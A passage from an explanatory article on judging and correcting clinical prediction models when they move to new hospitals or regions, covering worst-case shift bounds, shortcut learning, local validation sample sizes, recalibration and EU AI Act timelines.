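Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tried this on average outcomes and regression coefficients, not on the performance of prediction models. In simulations and census data where they knew the true value, the range always contained it and narrowed as they added statistics. The range often came close to a single value when they knew which characteristics determined who was in the source data.

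The result depends heavily on how freely the weights can vary between patients. The range from 0.775 to 0.85 comes from weighting all obese men equally. If the computer can weight each patient separately, it can put all the weight on misclassified patients, and the worst accuracy is then 0, provided those patients include enough obese and non-obese people of each sex.

The worst-case scheme in an appendix by El-Hay and Yanover weights patients separately. Instead of taking the weights closest to uniform, as their main method does, it takes the weights that fit the target's table and make the following as large as possible:

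weighted average loss − λ × divergence from equal weights

With λ at zero, this is a linear program, and some worst-case solution always puts all the weight on very few patients. With 30 published statistics, 31 patients are enough. A positive λ penalizes this concentration. The same algebra that gives the entropy weights shows that it multiplies each patient's weight by exp(loss / λ). If the loss is 1 for a misclassified patient and 0 for the rest, a misclassified patient counts 1.22 times as much as an otherwise identical, correctly classified one when λ is 5, and 2.72 times as much when λ is 1. El-Hay and Yanover note that raising λ may tighten the bound but reduce confidence in it. They give no rule for choosing λ and did not test the scheme.

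*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* assumes somewhat more information. The analyst knows how a few characteristics, such as income and education, are jointly distributed in the target, and knows the averages and variances of the rest. The method then searches for other characteristics, such as disability, that may also have influenced who entered the source data. If 4% of disabled source patients and 1% of the others are obese and die, the bound uses 4% for the whole target. It also uses the highest frequency for every other kind of patient, so the frequencies can add up to more than 100%, and the bound can be worse than the result in any possible region. In tests on simulated data and two sets of American health records, the bound was still close to the true loss.

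### The worst group in the source data

An analyst with no data from the target region can still look for a model's weaknesses. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a method for estimating how badly a model could perform if its patients changed in a way the user specifies.

The user decides which variables may shift and which must keep their distribution. To study hospitals that order blood tests differently for the same kinds of patients, the user would let test orders vary and hold demographics and disease status fixed. The user also picks a share of the source patients, say 40%, and the method finds the subgroup of that size with the highest expected loss. It selects patients using only the fixed and shifting variables, and the subgroup must have the same distribution of fixed variables as the full group.

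One machine-learning model estimates the expected loss for each combination of those variables. A second model estimates the cutoff above which the worst 40% of expected losses lie for each type of patient, as defined by the fixed variables. The estimate is the average loss above the cutoffs, plus a correction for errors in the two models, similar to the one in the doubly robust estimator.

Suppose a hospital tests 10% of patients, and the model is right about 80% of tested patients and 95% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 93.5%. If patients are ranked by their group's accuracy, the worst half includes all the tested patients, who make up 20% of it, and the model's accuracy in that half is 92%. The worst tenth contains only tested patients, so accuracy there is 80%. Taking the worst half allows any kind of patient to become up to twice as common, so 92% is the lowest accuracy possible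 in a region where test ordering has changed by no more than that and everything else is the same.

The clinical test used data on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. Sepsis affected 2.1% of patients there, and the researchers analysed a held-out sample of 10,000. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but a test-ordering rate of 23%, compared with 11% at the first. In the worst-case analysis, the rate reached 23% when the share was 39%. The model's real accuracy at the second hospital was almost the same as the estimate for that share, and well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

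The agreement was closer than the theory guarantees, since a worst-case estimate is only a lower bound. But the result comes from a single transfer, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to know which share to look at. Accuracy is also a weak measure for a condition this rare.

The analysis was more informative about where the model would struggle. The link between having a test and having sepsis weakened as the worst-performing group got smaller, so the model should do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A second model, trained to be stable when test ordering changes, did significantly better than the original when the worst group was 10% or less. The original model still beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score, at every group size.

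Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the method can only change how often events already in the source data occur. Emergency department records, for example, cannot be used to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. The method also needs a large dataset to evaluate very small shares of the source data, and it may underestimate the worst case for them.

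### When patients with the same record have a different risk

Similar patients may die more often in the target region, as they did in northern Brazil. An analyst can assume such a difference in risk and calculate how it would change the estimate.

In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) multiply every patient's odds by the same factor, as in the section on patient records, but try a range of values for it. The table does the same for the model from the first section, which gives half the patients a 20% risk and the other half a 60% risk. Both predictions are correct in the source. The last two rows go further by using a different factor for each group.

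| Change in the odds | Outcome frequency | Accuracy | AUC | Observed/expected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Halved for everybody | 27% | 66% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Doubled for everybody | 54% | 71% | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.23 |
| Doubled for low-risk, halved for high-risk | 38% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Halved for low-risk, doubled for high-risk | 43% | 82% | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.16 |

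When the odds of the outcome change equally for everyone, the AUC hardly changes and the main effect is on the observed/expected ratio. When the change differs between groups, the AUC can fall almost to chance while the overall outcome frequency stays near 40%. Detecting this fall requires the outcome frequency within each group.

Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest using what is known about the outcome frequency to choose the range of factors. Their example used patients who had heart surgery in the 1970s. The source was 430 people who declined to join a randomized trial, and the target was 337 people in the trial. In the source group, 18.6% died within ten years. The researchers allowed the target's death rate to be anywhere from half to double that, which meant multiplying the odds of death by between 0.39 and 3.5.

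The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27, and most of that range reflects the death rate. Giving every patient the source's average risk of 18.6% would have scored about 0.09 at the lowest death rate and 0.27 at the highest, so the model was no better than that simple rule at either end.

### When a range is too wide to act on

A range helps if it lies entirely above or below the decision threshold. In the first example, a hospital that requires an accuracy of at least 0.75 could accept the model, because the worst case is 0.775. A hospital that requires at least 0.80 could not decide, even with the extra cross-tabulation.

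Ranges can also be wide because they include populations that are unlikely to exist. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) argues that an earlier method often gives implausibly wide bounds on population averages, and narrows them using published averages and knowledge of whether a characteristic makes people more or less likely to enter the sample.

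One model can be better than another even when the ranges of their possible scores overlap. Suppose a patient's risk in the target is somewhere between 15% and 35%. A model that predicts 20% has an expected Brier score between 0.130 and 0.250, and a model that predicts 25% has one between 0.138 and 0.238. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the second model could be anywhere from 0.11 better to 0.11 worse. But both scores depend on the same unknown risk. At a risk of 15% the second model is worse by 0.0075, and at 35% it is better by 0.0125, so the real range of differences is about a tenth as wide.

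Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, calculate a range for the difference in Brier risk between an existing model and a new one before a hospital has its own outcomes. They let patients' odds of survival differ from the source by up to a chosen factor, in either direction and by an amount that can vary between patients. If the whole range favours one model after allowing for sampling error, the method supports that model. Otherwise the hospital should defer judgment.

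They tested this on two transfers of breast cancer models and one of models for Wilms' tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, dividing the source data in 100 ways for each. With the odds allowed to change by a factor of up to 1.22, the method supported the new model in 30, 11 and 8 of the 100 divisions. Subtracting separate ranges supported it in 1, 0 and 0. The supported model was always the one that later looked better on real outcomes. However, that was the new model in every case, so these data could not show whether either method would wrongly support a new model that was worse.

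With a factor of 1.65, the method supported a model in only one of the 300 divisions. The factor left unexplained between Brazil's regions early in the pandemic was larger, at about 2.2. For a shift of that size, this kind of analysis would nearly always support waiting for local outcomes.

### Using knowledge of causes

Knowing which processes differ between regions can rule out some of the worst cases. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls an average partially transportable if the source data and the assumptions confine it to a range narrower than 0 to 1. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates the upper end of such a range for a model's error.

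The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks the variables whose causes may work differently in the target. Among the causal models that reproduce the source data and agree with the diagram, a computer then searches for the one in which the prediction model performs worst. In one simulation, a classifier had error rates of 1% and 4% in two source populations but 90% in the worst possible target, because it relied on a variable whose behaviour could change. Another classifier had error rates of 3% and 5% in the source populations and stayed accurate in every target consistent with the diagram.

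*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains why such diagrams need to include hidden causes. In its example, the process that produces the outcome is the same in both populations, yet people with the same predictor value have a 6% risk in the source and a 34% risk in the target. This can happen when a hidden factor affects both the predictor and the outcome, as smoking does with yellow fingers and lung cancer.

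The tests used simulations and altered images of handwritten digits, not patient data. In the digit images, colour was linked to the correct answer in the source but might not be in the target. A standard classifier had a worst-case error of 95%, compared with 25% for one given the images in grey. The researchers knew that colour was the unreliable clue, but often nobody knows which features of a medical image are unreliable.

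### Clues that belong to one hospital

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to measure reliance on such clues without identifying them. Hospitals often send sicker patients to a particular scanner, so a model can learn to recognize the scanner instead of the disease. The researchers shuffled the pixels of each X-ray at random, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the proportions of dark and bright. They did the same with the points of heart recordings and with the words and letters of discharge summaries, then trained a new model on the shuffled data. Any skill it has beyond chance counts as a shortcut that will not work elsewhere:

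estimated AUC elsewhere = source AUC − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5

The table shows 7 of the 11 transfers they tested. Small departures from the formula come from rounding.

| Data | Source AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated AUC elsewhere | Actual AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
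| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Heart recordings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Across all 11 transfers, the estimate (PEst) differed from the actual AUC by 0.05 on average, and the source AUC differed from it by 0.17. The published summary gives 0.04 and 0.20, but in those figures overestimates and underestimates cancel, and datasets that appear several times get less weight. PEst was further off than the source AUC in only two transfers, both of the Stanford X-ray model, whose AUC barely fell.

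The largest error, 0.18, was for heart recordings, probably because shuffling left some medical information in them. One of the conditions was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often raises the recorded voltages, which shuffling does not change. The model trained on shuffled recordings had an AUC of 0.60 on shuffled recordings from another hospital, higher than in any other transfer.

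Ong Ly and colleagues stress that PEst is not a strict lower bound. It would not detect a shortcut that depends on the arrangement of an image but leaves its mix of dark and bright unchanged, so the estimate would be too high. A model trained on X-rays from both Boston and the US National Institutes of Health still had a lower AUC at Stanford (0.69) than on those two sources (0.85). PEst gave 0.67 for Stanford.

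PEst uses no information about the target, so it gives the same estimate for every new hospital. It also does not work for models that use tables of ages and illnesses, because a table has no arrangement of pixels or words to shuffle. For those models, an analyst can check whether a second program can identify which site the records came from, as researchers did with the European injury records.

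## Checking and correcting a model with local patients

Once a hospital knows the outcomes of some of its own patients, it can measure what the methods in the earlier sections had to assume. A few dozen patients can be enough to detect a large difference in risk. Among 30 typical patients in northern Brazil in early 2020, a hospital would have seen about 19 deaths, while a COVID-19 model from the south predicted 13. The 95% confidence interval for the observed/expected ratio would have been about 1.15 to 1.96, which is enough to show that the predicted risks were too low.

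The same 30 patients would give the AUC only to within about 0.18 either way, which is more than most regional changes in AUC. A small local sample is therefore most useful for checking the level of risk, which is also what estimates made from records without outcomes are most likely to get wrong.

### How many patients a local test needs

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group is only a starting point, and replaces it with a sample size calculation for each model and setting. The researcher guesses the outcome's frequency, the model's AUC and the spread of its predicted risks in the new population, usually from the original study, and decides how narrow the confidence interval for each performance measure should be. The calculation gives a minimum sample size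 for each measure, and the study needs the largest of these.

For the observed/expected ratio the formula is short:

standard error of ln(observed/expected) = √((1 − outcome frequency) / number of outcomes)

Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of outcomes, so a hospital needs far more patients when the outcome is rare. If 43% of patients have the outcome, 423 patients give an interval from about 0.90 to 1.12 around a true ratio of 1. If 7% do, the same interval requires about 4,240 patients. A hospital might accept a wider interval for the rarer outcome, since a 10% relative error in a 7% risk is less than one percentage point.

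Their worked example is the British model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, whose AUC barely varied between regions. Its developers had tested it on 8,239 patients in London, but vaccines and new treatments had since arrived, so it needed another test. Riley and colleagues assumed that 43% of patients would deteriorate, that the AUC would be 0.77 and that the predicted risks would match the observed ones. Measuring the AUC to within 0.05 takes 347 patients, and measuring the calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949, of whom 408 would be expected to deteriorate. The study therefore needs the larger number, or 999 patients if 5% have missing data.

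The table applies their formulas to samples of other sizes. The last column gives the range of observed rates that different samples could produce for patients with the same predicted risk. This range comes from their simulations of a model whose predictions are exactly right.

| Patients | Outcomes | Observed/expected, if truly 1 | Calibration slope, if truly 1 | AUC | Range of observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
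| 100 | 43 | 0.80 to 1.25 | ± 0.46 | ± 0.09 | 0.30 to 0.40 wide at the lowest and highest risks |
| 233 | 100 | 0.86 to 1.16 | ± 0.30 | ± 0.06 | 0.20 to 0.25 wide |
| 466 | 200 | 0.90 to 1.11 | ± 0.21 | ± 0.04 | 0.15 to 0.20 wide |
| 949 | 408 | 0.93 to 1.08 | ± 0.15 | ± 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 wide |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.95 to 1.05 | ± 0.10 | ± 0.02 | 0.05 to 0.10 wide |

In samples of 100 patients, a perfect model could look badly wrong. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed rate ranged from 0 to about 30% across samples. For larger samples, Riley and colleagues doubt that increasing the size from 949 to 2,137 patients would be worth the cost.

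The sample size needed depends on the spread of predicted risks as well as the number of outcomes. If the new region's patients are more alike than the original ones, their predicted risks lie closer together, and measuring the calibration slope takes more than 949 patients.

### Corrections, from the fewest local data to the most

**A new intercept** can be calculated from just the model's predictions for local patients and the number who had the outcome. The model from the first section gives half the patients a 20% risk and the other half 60%, so it predicts 40 outcomes per 100 patients. If 54 occur at the new hospital, adding 0.69 to the intercept doubles everyone's odds, which raises the risks to 33% and 75% and the predicted total to 54. Unlike the prevalence correction, this does not count any cases twice, because it starts from what the model already predicts for local patients.

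With 100 patients, the standard error of this new intercept is about 0.22. A true shift of that size would turn a 50% risk into about 55%. If the true shift is smaller, the hospital would on average get better predictions by keeping the original intercept.

**A new slope** also stretches or shrinks the predictions. The hospital fits a logistic regression whose only input is the model's own log odds:

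corrected log odds = intercept + slope × original log odds

The bypass-surgery model had a calibration slope of 0.634 in its second database. Correcting its predictions with that slope and an intercept of zero changes a predicted risk of 10% to 20%, and 80% to 71%. But in a sample of 100 patients, even a perfect model could have a slope anywhere from 0.54 to 1.46, so a correction based on so few patients could easily make the predictions worse.

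**A new decision cutoff** changes which patients the hospital treats as high-risk but not their predicted risks. A hospital that wants to flag 85% of ill patients sets the cutoff at the score that 85% of its known ill patients exceed. If it has 30 known ill patients, the share of ill patients it flags later could be 13 percentage points off target.

**Retraining** changes the weights of individual characteristics. Of these corrections, only retraining can raise the AUC, because the others don't change how patients are ranked. It also needs the most data, since a model retrained on a few dozen outcomes will overfit. The developer also has to share the weights.

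### What the corrections have achieved

In *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016) tested how much a local intercept helps. Using records of 7,435 women with breast cancer from eight countries, they fitted a model of the risk of death on seven countries and tested it on the eighth, leaving out each country in turn. From the spread of the results, they calculated the chance that the model would perform well in a new country, meaning an AUC of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. They did the same for a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, using 12 studies with 10,002 patients.

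Each model needed a baseline risk for the new place. Snell and colleagues took it from the new place's own patients, from the average of the other places, or from one similar place. For breast cancer, the similar place was the nearest country. For thrombosis, it was the study whose disease frequency was closest to the new place's.

| Where the level of risk came from | Breast cancer: chance of good performance | Thrombosis: chance of good performance | Thrombosis: likely range of observed/expected |
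|---|---|---|---|
| Local patients | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| Average of the other places | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.39 to 2.43 |
| One similar place | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.65 to 1.62 |

For breast cancer, borrowing the level of risk from the nearest country was the worst choice, so geographic closeness did not indicate similarity. Using local patients tripled the chance of good performance. The slope in this study compares predicted and observed death rates over time, so it improves when the baseline is right.

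A local intercept could not fix the thrombosis model's calibration slope, which does not depend on the intercept and varied too much between studies, from about 0.6 to 1.35. The local intercept did correct the total number of predicted cases, which might otherwise have been less than half or more than twice the real number. The model also had only three inputs (sex, recent surgery or bed rest, and a swollen calf), and its average AUC was 0.69, just below the threshold for good performance. Lowering that threshold to 0.65 raises the probability of good performance from 0.03 to 0.43, so the low probability partly reflects the threshold Snell and colleagues chose.

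The comparison also overstates how well the local intercept works, because the same patients were used to estimate it and to test the model. Even so, the thrombosis model predicted 5% to 14% too many cases. Fitting the intercept with the other weights held fixed would have made the predicted and observed totals equal, so the intercept must have been estimated in some other way.

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, trained neural networks to diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood tests and vital signs at four English NHS trusts, which run hospitals. They then tested each trust's model at the other three unchanged, with a new cutoff, and after retraining on half of the local training records. They set the cutoff to flag 85% of infected patients. Each figure in the table is the average for the three models from the other trusts.

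| Trust | Infected patients available for setting the cutoff | AUC, unchanged | AUC, retrained | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new cutoff | Sensitivity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 145 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 |
| Portsmouth | 439 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| Birmingham | 93 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 |
| Bedfordshire | 30 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

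Most of the improvement came from the new cutoff. At Portsmouth it found 12 more of every 100 infected patients, and retraining added only one more. Retraining raised the AUC by 0.02 at most. The new cutoff also causes more false alarms, because any cutoff that flags more ill patients also flags more healthy ones.

Bedfordshire's test set had only 29 infected patients, too few to tell the methods apart. At Oxford, the cutoff was set on data from the first wave of the pandemic and tested on patients from the second, which may be why sensitivity stayed below the 85% target.

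The unchanged models also used local data. Yang and colleagues rescaled each trust's blood tests and vital signs by that trust's own averages and spread, which requires local records but no outcomes. They emphasize that every method gave a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who did not have COVID-19) above 0.959, but flagging no one in Birmingham would have given 0.956, since 95.6% of the test patients there did not have the disease.

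Before correcting a model, a hospital should find out why its predictions are wrong. If the hospital's records miss some outcomes, as some of the American databases in the stroke test may have done, a model recalibrated to them would match the records almost perfectly but underestimate every patient's risk. More data from the same records would not reveal the mistake.

### Reading a local result

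*Rethinking external validation for the target population* uses the similarity scores described earlier to tell whether a poor local result comes from the model or from patients unlike those it was trained on. It tests this on models predicting death within 30 days of a heart-valve implant, using data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals. Each hospital in turn served as the new site for a model trained on the other four.

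How to interpret the result depends on where doctors will use the model. If they will use it only at the original hospitals, the researchers use the new site's patients to test whether the model is sound, weighting them to resemble the original patients. After weighting, the gap between the new site and the original hospitals shrank or vanished for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, but remained for Hospital 5. The researchers conclude that the model was sound in the first three cases but might be less reliable than it seemed in the last.

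If doctors will use the model at the new site, its performance on unfamiliar patients matters as much as its performance on any others. The remedy for the higher prediction error on these patients depends on how many there are. Hospitals 2 and 3 had few, so they could use the model and withhold predictions for those patients. The other three hospitals had a large share, and the researchers recommend adapting the model there.

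These results are hard to interpret because the measure of error was the Brier score. A perfect prediction has an expected score of 0.074 for a patient with an 8% risk, against 0.029 for a patient with a 3% risk. Unfamiliar patients are probably sicker, so their score should be higher even if the model were right about all of them. The hospitals also had few deaths. Hospital 5 had about 45, so its unfamiliar group may have had only a handful.

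A validation study may also not match the model's planned use. Alpers and Westphal adapt the estimand, a term from clinical trials for the exact quantity researchers want to know. Their version has six parts. The prediction task, the model and the performance measures are the same in the study and in use, but the clinical context, the patients and the technical requirements (such as how complete the data must be) can differ. Researchers write down all six parts for the planned use and again for the study they can carry out, and the differences between the two are the validation gap.

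A hospital in northern Brazil might have wanted to know how well calibrated a model was for its patients in 2021. The Brazilian test measured accuracy in early 2020, among patients from unnamed parts of the north. Because the time, place and measure all differ, no statistical adjustment to the accuracy figure would give the hospital the calibration it wanted.

Alpers and Westphal tried their framework on a stroke trial, predicting death within 14 days in the five countries with the most patients. On average, the AUC was 0.012 lower in a country left out of the training data than in new patients from the training countries, and the difference could easily be zero. With 5,000 training patients, they expected an AUC of 0.782 in the training countries (95% interval 0.730 to 0.833) and 0.772 in a new one (0.665 to 0.881). The interval for a new country was about twice as wide, so the main effect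 of moving was greater uncertainty about performance, which the averages don't show. Alpers and Westphal list as a limitation that the framework describes a gap but does not measure how much it matters.

Validation studies usually ignore the uncertainty in a model's weights, which come from a limited sample and would have been different with another sample of the same size. To account for this, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, drew 5,000 plausible sets of weights for a model and scored each on the same test patients. They then split the total variance of each performance measure into a part due to the weights and a part due to the limited number of test patients.

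Their example uses the same 40,830 heart-attack patients as the mortality model in the first section. They fitted a model on 1,231 patients from one region and tested it on 1,717 from another, with just under 100 deaths in each group.

| Measure | Result | Usual 95% interval | Interval with both sources | Share due to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
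| AUC | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| Observed/expected | 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.92 | 0.56 to 1.02 | 57% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

A hospital that plans to use this exact model can rely on the usual interval, which shows that the predicted risks are too high for its patients. The wider interval matters to someone deciding whether to collect more test patients or build a better model. Even with unlimited test patients, the standard deviation of the slope would fall only from 0.234 to 0.207, so more development data would help far more. The wider interval also matters to a hospital that retrains the model on a small local sample, because the new weights will be unstable too.

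### One outside test or repeated local ones

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the final test of a model. Researchers often choose external data because they are available, and companies then sell the model to hospitals with quite different patients. Epic, which makes hospital record software, reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 for its sepsis model using data from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would adjust the next version to each hospital's patients.

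*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023) proposes that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. It adds that a model with inputs about how a hospital operates should not be expected to work as well at other hospitals. In the paper's view, if a model that predicts readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining.

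Many hospitals may lack the data for this. Youssef and colleagues write that such a hospital can run the model in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to staff, and then compare the predictions with patients' outcomes. They cite a general deterioration model that researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic.

That works when outcomes are common and quick. The busiest of the five Dutch heart-valve hospitals had 2,672 patients in a registry covering 11 years, and about 75 died within 30 days. At that rate it would need more than a decade to record 100 deaths, so it could not repeat the test each year. Such a hospital could check and correct the overall level of risk, but to do the same for the slope it would have to pool patients with neighbouring hospitals, which is external validation again.

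Repeated testing can also mislead once doctors act on the predictions, because the extra care they give can prevent the predicted outcomes and make a sound model seem to overstate the risk. If the hospital then recalibrates a predicted risk of 40% down to 20%, doctors may stop giving the treatment that was keeping their patients' risk down. Silent mode avoids this because nobody acts on the predictions, but it is only possible before the model goes into use or for patients whose doctors do not see its output.

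Other researchers want both kinds of test. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool that doctors will use beyond its original setting, and says that researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends local and silent testing for a model that one hospital will use, and tests at several hospitals for one that will be used more widely. This seems sensible, since a local test cannot help a developer decide whether to offer a model to the next hospital. Yet Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found that fewer than 4% of studies in leading medical informatics journals over 13 years tested their systems on data from another setting.

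### What European law will require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. As far as the system's purpose requires, these data must take into account the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use it. Under Article 42, a developer who trained and tested the system on data reflecting that setting is presumed to comply with this requirement. Neither article sets a minimum number of patients or requires a test at each hospital.

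The requirement does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to the law firm Cobalt. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they apply from 2 December 2027. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so some clinical prediction models may face the earlier deadline. Both dates are fixed even if the technical standards for meeting the requirements are not ready, according to Paul Weiss, another law firm.
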